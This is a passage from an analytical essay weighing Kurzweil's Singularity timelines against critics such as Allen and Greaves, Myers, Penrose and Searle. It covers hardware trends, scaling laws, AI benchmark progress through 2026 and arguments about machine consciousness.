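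There are also good arguments for specialised chips. They have beaten general-purpose ones when the market was large enough, and the graphics processor is the best example. In 2014 Markov described it as better than ordinary processors in some cases and worse in others, but it went on to run most of the world's AI. Running language models is now a huge market and uses a narrow set of operations, which suits a specialised machine. Ulmann and colleagues cite an estimate that running a trained model, rather than training it, can account for more than 90 percent of its total energy and cost. A chip that only ran trained models could therefore still repay its development.

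Brain-like and analogue chips can also share silicon's advantages. Intel makes Loihi 2 in one of its own advanced factories, and Leroux and colleagues based their circuits on a standard manufacturing process. These designs need new software and circuits but not a new industry, whereas quantum and biological computers need nearly everything built from scratch. The first successful alternatives to conventional computers could therefore plausibly be parts of silicon chips, working beside digital processors that do the rest of the work.

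Silicon's lead may also shrink if chips approach their estimated efficiency ceiling in the mid-2030s, because rivals would then be competing with a technology that is improving more slowly. However, Aimone warns that nanotubes and superconducting circuits have theoretical limits only slightly better than silicon's, so they might not improve much beyond it.

Kurzweil's 2029 date does not depend on any of these machines. His 2045 date depends on whether a new machine would make prices fall faster every year or only cut them once. If analogue computing delivered Kurzweil's full factor of 100 on every part of an AI system at no extra cost, and prices then kept falling at the old rate, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the late 2070s instead of about 2090.

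## The objection that software is the missing part

People could have cheaper calculation, from silicon or anything else, and still not know how to write an intelligent program. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves used this point to argue against Kurzweil's 2045 date in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that hardware can improve very quickly, but expected the software to take far longer.

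### Allen and Greaves's premises

Allen and Greaves regard the law of accelerating returns as a generalisation about past progress, not a law of physics. In a passage excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they write that such laws "will work until they don't". They add that running existing programs faster would not bring about the Singularity. It would require smarter programs, which people could not write without first understanding how human thought works. They thought science in 2011 was "just scraping the surface" of that.

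AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the rest of the argument by how someone might get the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think none of these is likely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves expect understanding to come too slowly because neuroscience advances irregularly. For example, nobody could have scheduled the discovery of long-term potentiation, the strengthening of connections between neurons with use. Progress is also slowed by what they call the complexity brake. The more closely researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more often they have to revise their theories. Kurzweil's timetable would require brain science to speed up enormously, but Allen and Greaves expect the complexity brake to hold it back.

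Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows where the parts are but not what they do. They compared the task to simulating a bird in flight, for which a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* uses the same example. As for building a mind from scratch, Allen and Greaves saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially, and they expected the complexity brake to slow it too.

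They do not claim that machines can never match people. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they accept that the brain is a finite set of neurons obeying physical principles, so the brake must eventually release.

AI Impacts finds the argument hard to judge because it contains no measurements. To show that people will miss a particular date, one needs to know how slow progress is and how distant the goal is. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, had made the same complaint about Kurzweil, who gave no starting value for the exponential growth he claimed in knowledge of the brain and no way to measure it.

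### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine a week later with *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer earlier criticisms, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He had already accepted in 2001 that hardware alone was not enough.

He also thought software was improving, though more slowly than hardware. In a reply published by Edge, he noted that speech-recognition software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, and that by 2001 a much more accurate program with 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. At those rates, developers in 2029 would be about 25 times as productive as in 2001, while a dollar would buy more than 200 million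 times as much computation. That was too slow to count on developers writing a mind by hand, so Kurzweil looked for an existing design to copy.

Kurzweil expected the design for the software to come from the brain. In the 2001 essay, he describes how researchers could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every connection. He also predicts that scanners outside the skull will become more precise, and that by about 2030 billions of nanobots will travel through the brain's capillaries and examine its neurons up close. Researchers would then work out what each region computes and write programs that do the same, as Lloyd Watts had begun to do for hearing. Kurzweil told Edge that it was conservative to expect a complete map of the brain, with mathematical models of every region, within 30 years.

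In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He expected researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how groups of neurons connect, then apply the methods in AI. His preferred plan therefore depends on understanding the brain, so the complexity brake would apply to it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended the approach Kurzweil had disowned, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

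### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil's best-known argument that people could master the brain's design is that the instructions for building it are short. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by his count. Because much of the genome repeats, he estimates that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equates it with a million lines of code.

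A complete list of the brain's connections would be far longer. If the brain has 10¹⁴ connections, and each can lead to any of 10¹¹ neurons, recording one destination takes about 37 bits and recording them all takes about 460 trillion bytes. The genome cannot contain such a list, so Kurzweil concludes that it must contain rules that cells apply repeatedly. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly a billion copies of one pattern-recognising module.

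Biologists objected strongly. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers argued that the genome contains a set of molecular tools, not the brain's design, and that the brain emerges as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example is RHEB, a protein found in the brain that is only 184 amino acids long. It would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting, but understanding what it does requires knowing how it interacts with several other proteins, which biologists learned from experiments.

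Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome. He said he meant only that the design could not require trillions of lines of code, since the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with the world. Myers replied that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, and that one cannot learn how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors.

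In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella sided more with Myers than with Kurzweil. He argues that no brain exists before interaction with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need to hear language. He accepts that the brain repeats its modules, but each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body. The visual cortex, where the pattern is fairly regular, is the easiest region to model and a poor guide to the regions that handle abstract thought.

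Kurzweil is right that the brain's starting design cannot contain more information than its sources supply, and the genome is one of the main sources. Myers's comparison with games works because programmers add information from outside. For the brain, much of that information comes from experience, which Kurzweil counts separately. In 2001 he estimated that interaction with the world increases the brain's complexity more than ten million times. But his argument needs more than a limit on information, because even a short description can be extremely hard to find. A modern encryption key is only 32 bytes long, and nobody can guess one. The genome also relies on chemistry to carry out its instructions, and a programmer would have to simulate that chemistry or find a substitute.

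Language models later provided an example of a small design that learns a large amount of content. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about a thousand lines that trains GPT-2 without a larger software library. The weights of the smallest GPT-2 take up about 500 million bytes, and the program sets them by processing text. This supports Kurzweil's view that a learning system can have a short design. It also supports Novella's point, because the program produces nothing useful without the text.

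### Aaronson and Pinker

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity Is Far*. He thought the Singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics, but he did not expect it before 2045 or even 2300. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that had to be answered first. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

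Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied in the comments that Moore's law was useless for timing a research breakthrough. He thought this counted against Aaronson as much as against Kurzweil, because not knowing how to build something feels like knowing that it is far off. He gave the example of heavier-than-air flight, which looked fifty years away, or impossible, when it was five years away. Aaronson's guess now looks much too long. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

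The psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust" that solves every problem. In 2018, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the size of a neural network is not enough to give it structure. In a later debate on Aaronson's blog, he added that there are as many kinds of intelligence as goals and environments, so he expected better and better gadgets but no "wonder algorithm".

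Pinker's remark about size is correct if taken literally, because a huge untrained network produces gibberish. But he and Allen both expected the missing part to be insight into how minds work, and most of it turned out to be data and a training method that researchers already had.

### What brain research has delivered

Brain science advanced, but it did not supply the software for today's AI. In 1986 biologists published a map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Nearly forty years later, nobody had turned the map into a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. This is good evidence for Allen and Greaves's claim that a wiring diagram is not enough.

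Larger maps have appeared since. In 2024 an international group published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In the same year researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of a brain, with about 150 million connections. The images took up 1,400 trillion bytes. In 2001 Kurzweil had expected a scan of the whole brain to yield thousands of trillions of bytes, only a few times as much as this sample. He was thinking of the extracted information, not the raw images, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows how much data researchers have to process to extract that information.

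The European Union's Human Brain Project spent about 600 million euros between 2013 and 2023. Its first director, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project produced useful atlases and software, but no working simulation of a human brain. Kurzweil expected a complete set of models of the brain's regions by about 2031, which looked very unlikely as of 2026.

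Earlier brain research did influence AI. Artificial neural networks are loosely based on neurons, and studies of the visual cortex inspired a type of network that is good at recognising images. Kurzweil can fairly count these as the "biologically inspired methods" he mentioned in his reply to Allen. But engineers took these ideas from neuroscience decades ago, without nanobots or detailed brain scans.

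### Programs that learn

The turning point came in 2012, a year after Allen and Greaves's article, when a network called AlexNet beat every rival in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Researchers at the University of Toronto trained it for about a week on two Nvidia gaming cards, using 1.2 million labelled pictures. The basic training method was from the 1980s. The team contributed several improvements, but most of the software had existed for decades, and researchers had lacked the data and computing power to make it work well.

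Today's language models learn in a similar way. The program gives the network a piece of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, a network has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these affect which word comes next. Developers then train the model further on human judgements and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Since 2024 they have also trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computation for each answer.

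None of this requires a theory of human thought. Developers know the training procedure in every detail, but they only partly understand how the finished network produces its answers. This contradicts Allen and Greaves's central premise, quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, that people cannot create the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Their defenders can reply that the premise concerned software able to set off the Singularity, which nobody has built yet. But Allen and Greaves also gave the premise as their reason for doubting that AI research could succeed from scratch.

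Kurzweil's preferred route did not produce these systems either, though a less prominent one in his writings came close to describing how they were made. In the 2001 essay, he suggested that people might train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and that computers would be able to read by the 2010s. People could then have them read "all of the world's literature". He expected machines to understand language before they read everything, whereas language models learned to handle language by reading. His description is still closer to what happened than anything in Allen and Greaves, and it did not depend on scanning a brain.

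### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict fairly accurately how much a language model will improve when they make it larger. They measure its errors by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

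L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 represents the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training takes about 6·N·D operations.

The model that the team built to test this formula, Chinchilla, has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.94, of which 0.25 is avoidable. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, training takes 100 times as much computation and the avoidable part falls to 0.12. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 14 percent to 16 percent. (Besiroglu and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in 2024, got different constants but a curve of the same shape.)

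The gain in prediction from this hundredfold increase is small, but small gains have often brought large improvements in what models can do. Once a model has learned grammar and common facts, most of its remaining errors involve harder things, such as the next step of a proof. The formula can't be used to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Much like Kurzweil's price curve, it describes a pattern in past results, so Allen's warning that such laws work until they don't applies to it too.

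Scaling laws count against Allen and Greaves because nearly the same software keeps improving when people give it more computation and text. But each halving of the avoidable loss takes about 100 times more computation, so steady progress requires exponential growth in computing, as Quiggin suggested for weather forecasting. AI companies have kept improving their models despite these diminishing returns by spending more on computation.

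Developers may run out of text before they run out of money. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since turned to model-generated text and to problems with checkable answers. A new kind of computer would not produce more human writing, so this limit is the same for all hardware.

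### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms

Kurzweil's price curve leaves out how much people will spend on one program, which has changed far more than the price of computing. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations and that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, an increase of about 40 million times in eleven years. On Kurzweil's curve, computing per dollar rises only about 2,500 times over the same period, and real prices fell more slowly than that. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

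The same pattern has continued. Training computation has grown fivefold each year. If budgets and the length of training runs had stayed the same, each fivefold increase would have taken four years at the rate Epoch AI finds for improvements in the price-performance of AI chips.

Algorithms have improved as well. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to 2.8 times as much computation each year. *The Price of Progress* estimates a similar gain, about threefold a year, from the falling price of using AI models. Multiplying the three sources of growth together gives the growth in "effective" computation, which hardware alone would have had to provide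 if algorithms had not improved. The last column divides that growth among the sources on a logarithmic scale, rounded to the nearest five percent.

| Source of progress | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.5 times | 15% |
| Larger budgets and longer training | 3.3 times | 45% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 times | 40% |
| All together | 14 times | 100% |

The shares are rough because the figures come from somewhat different periods, but the falling price of computing, on which Kurzweil based his dates, appears to account for the smallest of the three. This explains how AI could advance so quickly while the decline in prices lagged increasingly behind his curve.

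The estimate also settles part of the dispute about software. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), Kurzweil said that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially, and he kept 2029 as his date for an artificial brain. By this measure he was right about software, which improved much faster than the six-year doubling he had assumed in 2001, although that figure was for developer productivity, a different quantity. Allen and Greaves had expected AI research to show no such trend.

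But hardware and software progress are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many individual software improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the total gain. Most of the gain seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the earlier design grows with computation, so it would have looked much less impressive on 2012 hardware. Someone who invented it in the 1990s might have tested it, seen little benefit and given up. If that is typical, cheap hardware helps people discover better software, and Kurzweil had some reason to expect the two to arrive together.

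Spending cannot keep growing at this rate until 2045. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent in a year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. If that growth continued, by 2035 they would be investing about as much as the world economy now produces. Rising budgets can therefore make up for slow progress in chips for a few more years, long enough to matter for Kurzweil's 2029 prediction. After that, further growth in computation would depend mostly on it getting cheaper, as Kurzweil assumed.

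Training also takes computation that his brain estimate leaves out. His figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is for running a brain, and he expected a machine's education to take a few weeks or even days. A machine of that speed would have needed about 65 years to train GPT-4. OpenAI finished in months by using thousands of chips at once.

### What AI could do by 2026

In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the singularity, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely. They said no program came close to passing because image understanding was one of AI's great unsolved problems. Commercial AI models now describe pictures routinely. Few people would call them conscious for that reason, but training solved a problem that had seemed to require a much deeper understanding of the mind.

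More recent tests require skills that few people have. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, is a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set between those dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for most of the gain.

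METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026 METR had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure reliably. Most of these tasks involve software, and employers expect skilled workers to succeed much more than half the time.

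ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of about 0.5 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The same model scored 99.9 percent that day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers, so the difference came from the surrounding software. Allen and Greaves were right that software matters a great deal, even if they were wrong about where it would come from.

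### What may still be missing

These results have not persuaded everyone that human-level AI is near. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks a machine also needs a model of the physical world to predict the results of its actions, which a child acquires with far less data than a language model uses. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. He has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training, and that engineers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols.

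Expert forecasts are also later than Kurzweil's. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of specialists when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. This demanding definition is closer to the expertise in thousands of fields that Kurzweil asks for now than to the Turing test he used in 2005. The institute has noted that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

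The sceptics may be right about 2029. A model can do very well on short, well-defined tests and still fail at a job that lasts for months, and no formula connects a model's loss on a page of text to its success in such a job. But LeCun and Marcus object to what programs learn and how engineers build them. Both expect the better systems they describe to run on ordinary digital computers, and LeCun's experimental world models already run on graphics processors.

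Kurzweil did not think that human-level AI needed a new kind of computer either. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he used the semiconductor industry's projections to predict that the necessary hardware, capable of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would cost $1,000 by about 2020. His price forecast was too optimistic, but companies could afford the difference. If human-level AI still needs a new idea, conventional chips will probably be able to run it, unless it takes thousands of times more computation than today's methods. In that case, the price of computing would matter again, and so would the question of what replaces silicon.

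## The objection that digital computers are the wrong kind of machine

LeCun and Marcus want better programs for ordinary computers. Other critics think no program would be enough, because brains have something that digital computers lack. They disagree about what that is. A computer might be unable to do some of the things people do. It might do them all without being conscious, meaning it would not feel like anything to be that machine. Or it might be conscious but still not be the person whose mind someone had copied into it.

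Kurzweil judges human-level AI by what a machine can do, so a machine that passed every test would fulfil his prediction for 2029 even if it felt nothing. The Singularity also depends on consciousness and personal survival. Unconscious machines could speed up research as much as conscious ones, but Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines and eventually to live as software. Few would choose that if the result felt nothing or was somebody else. A critic could therefore accept the 2029 prediction and still think that the merger requires a new kind of hardware, however cheap ordinary chips become.

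### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that computers cannot match human ability. He relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check every proof. For any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, it would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

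Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program, which is equivalent to a formal system, can prove exactly what human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound, meaning that they establish only truths.
3. They can therefore see that the program's Gödel statement is true.
4. The program cannot prove that statement, so mathematicians can establish something it cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
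5. Human understanding is therefore not computation.

Kurzweil answers that people cannot solve Gödel's impossible problems either. They can only make estimates, and so can computers. Logicians usually give a more precise reply, that mathematicians must know a system is consistent before they can see that its Gödel statement is true. A program that captured all of human mathematical reasoning would be so complicated that nobody could be sure it was sound, or even recognise it as a description of themselves.

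Penrose tried to get around this in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) by working out what would follow if he knew he was sound and also knew which program he was. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that assuming one knows oneself to be sound leads to a contradiction on its own, whether or not one is a computer, so the contradiction does not show that minds are not computers.

A program that searches for long enough can find any proof that exists in a given formal system, so the success of AI at research-level mathematics does not refute Penrose. But his argument does not rule out human-level AI in practice, because mathematicians have solved a finite number of problems and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from solving all of them.

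### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer could simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide one, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he looked for the process in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Their proposal adds these steps:

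1. Human understanding depends on a physical process that no computer can simulate.
2. The best candidate is a new kind of quantum collapse, in which gravity forces a system that is in two states at once to settle into one.
3. Microtubules can stay in two states for long enough to collapse in this way, and the collapse affects how neurons fire.
4. A machine without this process can neither understand nor be conscious.

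Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such states could last. A system can stay in a combination of two states only while nothing around it registers which one it is in. Inside a cell, ions and water molecules register this almost immediately, an effect called decoherence. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once, and collisions would end that state within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For a microtubule, the time is roughly

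τ = a³·√(m·k·T)/(N·g·q²·s)

where a is the distance to the nearest ion, m the ion's mass, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. N is the number of elementary charges involved, q the size of each charge, g the constant in the law of electrical force, and s the distance between the two positions the charges occupy. Tegmark got about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

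Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, replied that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. He had set s at 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, whereas in Penrose and Hameroff's theory atomic nuclei shift by only about their own width, roughly ten million times less. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the quantum states would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that the states could last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if the water around the microtubules is unusually ordered. They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes quantum states last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that this objection gets the temperature regime wrong.

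The corrected times still leave the theory with a difficulty, because small quantum states take longer to collapse under gravity than large ones. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Penrose and Hameroff first proposed collapses after 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. Each collapse would involve about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the protein units of microtubules. But 25 milliseconds is 250 times the 10⁻⁴ seconds that Hagan and colleagues calculated without ordered water. A 2014 version needs only 10⁻⁷ seconds, but it requires 10¹⁵ tubulins to share one quantum state, 50,000 times as many as before.

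Recent experiments show some quantum behaviour in microtubules. Ma and Wang describe work in which energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule and lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds. That distance is less than the length of one tubulin, and most of the evidence comes from material outside a living brain. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* calls for direct measurements of quantum coherence in microtubules.

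Other evidence comes from anaesthesia. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, cites his laboratory's study *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. Rats in that study took longer to pass out when given a drug that binds to microtubules. This is a good reason to think that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but microtubules could matter to consciousness without doing any quantum computing.

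In 2001, Kurzweil replied to Penrose that nothing suggested microtubules contribute to thinking, and that even if they did, the extra complexity would delay his dates by only a decade or two. He gives much the same reply to other doubts about his brain estimate. Under the theory's numbers, the added complexity would be very large. Ma and Wang put the brain's tubulins at about 10¹⁹, and in the 2014 version of the theory, collapses occur ten million times a second. If each tubulin performed one calculation per collapse, a single brain would do 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's figure for all of humanity.

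But Penrose claims that the brain does something other than computing, so no amount of extra computing would make up for it. Kurzweil's better reply is that if biology can use a quantum effect, engineers can learn to use it too. That would save his Singularity, but only by giving up digital computers. The quantum computers now in development would not help, because conventional computers can simulate them.

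### The claim that the brain is analogue

A simpler objection makes no use of Gödel or gravity:

1. The voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain vary continuously.
2. A digital computer stores each quantity with a limited number of digits.
3. A digital simulation therefore leaves out part of what the brain does.
4. Thinking depends on the part it leaves out.

The last step is the doubtful one, because brains are noisy. Tegmark gives the voltage across a neuron's membrane as about −0.07 volts at rest and 0.03 volts when it fires, a range of 0.1 volts. If noise shifts the voltage by 0.0001 volts, the neuron has about 1,000 distinguishable levels, which 10 bits can record. An eleventh bit would mostly record noise. The 16-bit numbers common in AI can distinguish 65,536 levels.

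Someone could object that the brain is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they change what it does, and a simulation would soon diverge from the brain it copied. If differences doubled every ten milliseconds, for example, ten more bits of precision would delay the divergence by only a tenth of a second. But the real brain would also have behaved differently if a few molecules had collided differently. A simulation can talk as sensibly as a particular person without predicting what that person will say next week, and that is enough for human-level AI.

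Kurzweil accepts that the brain is largely analogue but treats its difference from digital computers as a matter of efficiency. He cites a San Diego experiment as evidence that artificial neurons can work in place of living ones. Researchers connected electronic neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kinds of pattern as a fully living one. However, the electronic neurons were analogue circuits, and the lobster network was tiny. The experiment therefore supports his claim that neurons are replaceable more than it supports digital simulation.

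The objection survives only as a point about how much computation is needed. If thinking depends on very fine chemical detail, simulating it digitally could take far more computation than Kurzweil allows for, and analogue hardware might then be the only practical option.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's 1999 book for The New York Review of Books. He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but denied that they would understand or experience any of it.

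His best-known argument is a thought experiment, which he described in Scientific American in 1990. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to put together, and they identify each symbol only by its shape. People outside pass in questions, and he passes back symbols that they read as fluent answers. He still understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thought that a good way to test a theory of mind was to imagine doing what it says creates understanding. The argument is:

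1. A computer program manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them meaning, as the man in the room shows.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.
5. Brains do produce minds, so any other system that does so must share the brain's relevant causal powers.

Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only the central processor. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil pointed out that he understands English, though none of his neurons does. Searle answered that neither the man nor the whole computer has a way to get from the symbols to what they mean. In earlier work, Searle had imagined the man memorising all the rules, so that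 the entire system was inside his head, and thought the man would still not understand Chinese.

The two men's arguments appeared again in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a book of essays by Kurzweil's critics with his replies. Kurzweil argued that by Searle's logic a brain shouldn't understand anything either, because a concentration of neurotransmitter means nothing by itself. But Searle thought the brain's chemistry causes understanding directly, as the chemistry of a stomach causes digestion, and he had never said that the brain understands by handling symbols.

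Kurzweil is right that the man's ignorance does not prove that the whole system understands nothing, but this reply does not prove that the system understands anything. People's intuitions about whether it does differ sharply. Moravec (1999), in *Letter from Hans Moravec*, attributed the dispute to a gulf between traditional philosophy of mind and the newer sciences of mind.

Searle's stronger point was that simulating a process is different from reproducing it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. Kurzweil replied that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest one, and that he meant "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain. Searle answered that this phrase is ambiguous, since a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in its answers but not in the conscious thoughts that accompany his arithmetic. Kurzweil's example also supports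 Searle's point, because an artificial stomach digests with real acid and enzymes, which no program contains. Searle had no objection in principle to a conscious machine made from something other than neurons, but he denied that the right program would be enough to make one.

Kurzweil never claimed to be able to prove him wrong. In 2001 he wrote that no objective test can establish whether something is conscious, because an observer can measure only behaviour and brain activity. He expected machines to be so convincing that people would accept them as conscious, and called this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument". KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) transcribes a debate at MIT in which Kurzweil and the computer scientist David Gelernter discussed whether people could build conscious machines or only superintelligent "zombies", which act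 like conscious beings but feel nothing.

### Integrated information theory

Searle did not say which causal powers matter. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi began to develop in the early 2000s, gives a definite answer. Tononi observes that each experience is a unified whole, and infers that its physical basis must be unified too. He measures this unity with Φ (phi), which is roughly how much more the whole system determines about its own past and future than its parts do separately.

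Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Their present positions together determine both previous ones, which is two bits of information. The present position of one switch alone doesn't show where that switch was before. In an early, simple version of the theory, Φ is therefore two bits. In a chain of switches where signals only run forward, Φ is zero.

Applied to computers, the theory yields this argument:

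1. How conscious a system is depends on its Φ, which is a property of its physical parts and how they affect one another.
2. Each transistor in a conventional computer directly affects only a few others, and the machine as a whole has very little integration.
3. Changing the program does not change this.
4. A conventional computer could therefore simulate a human brain perfectly and have almost no consciousness.
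5. A machine whose parts were physically connected as neurons are could be highly conscious.

Tononi and his colleagues designed a simple computer of a little over a hundred units that exactly simulated a network of four units. By their measure, the four-unit network was one integrated whole, but the computer broke up into small fragments, whatever it was simulating.

If the theory is correct, it is the clearest reason a new kind of computer might be necessary. Even neuromorphic chips might not qualify. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, uses shared digital circuits to update many artificial neurons in turn, so its physical connections do not match those of the network it runs.

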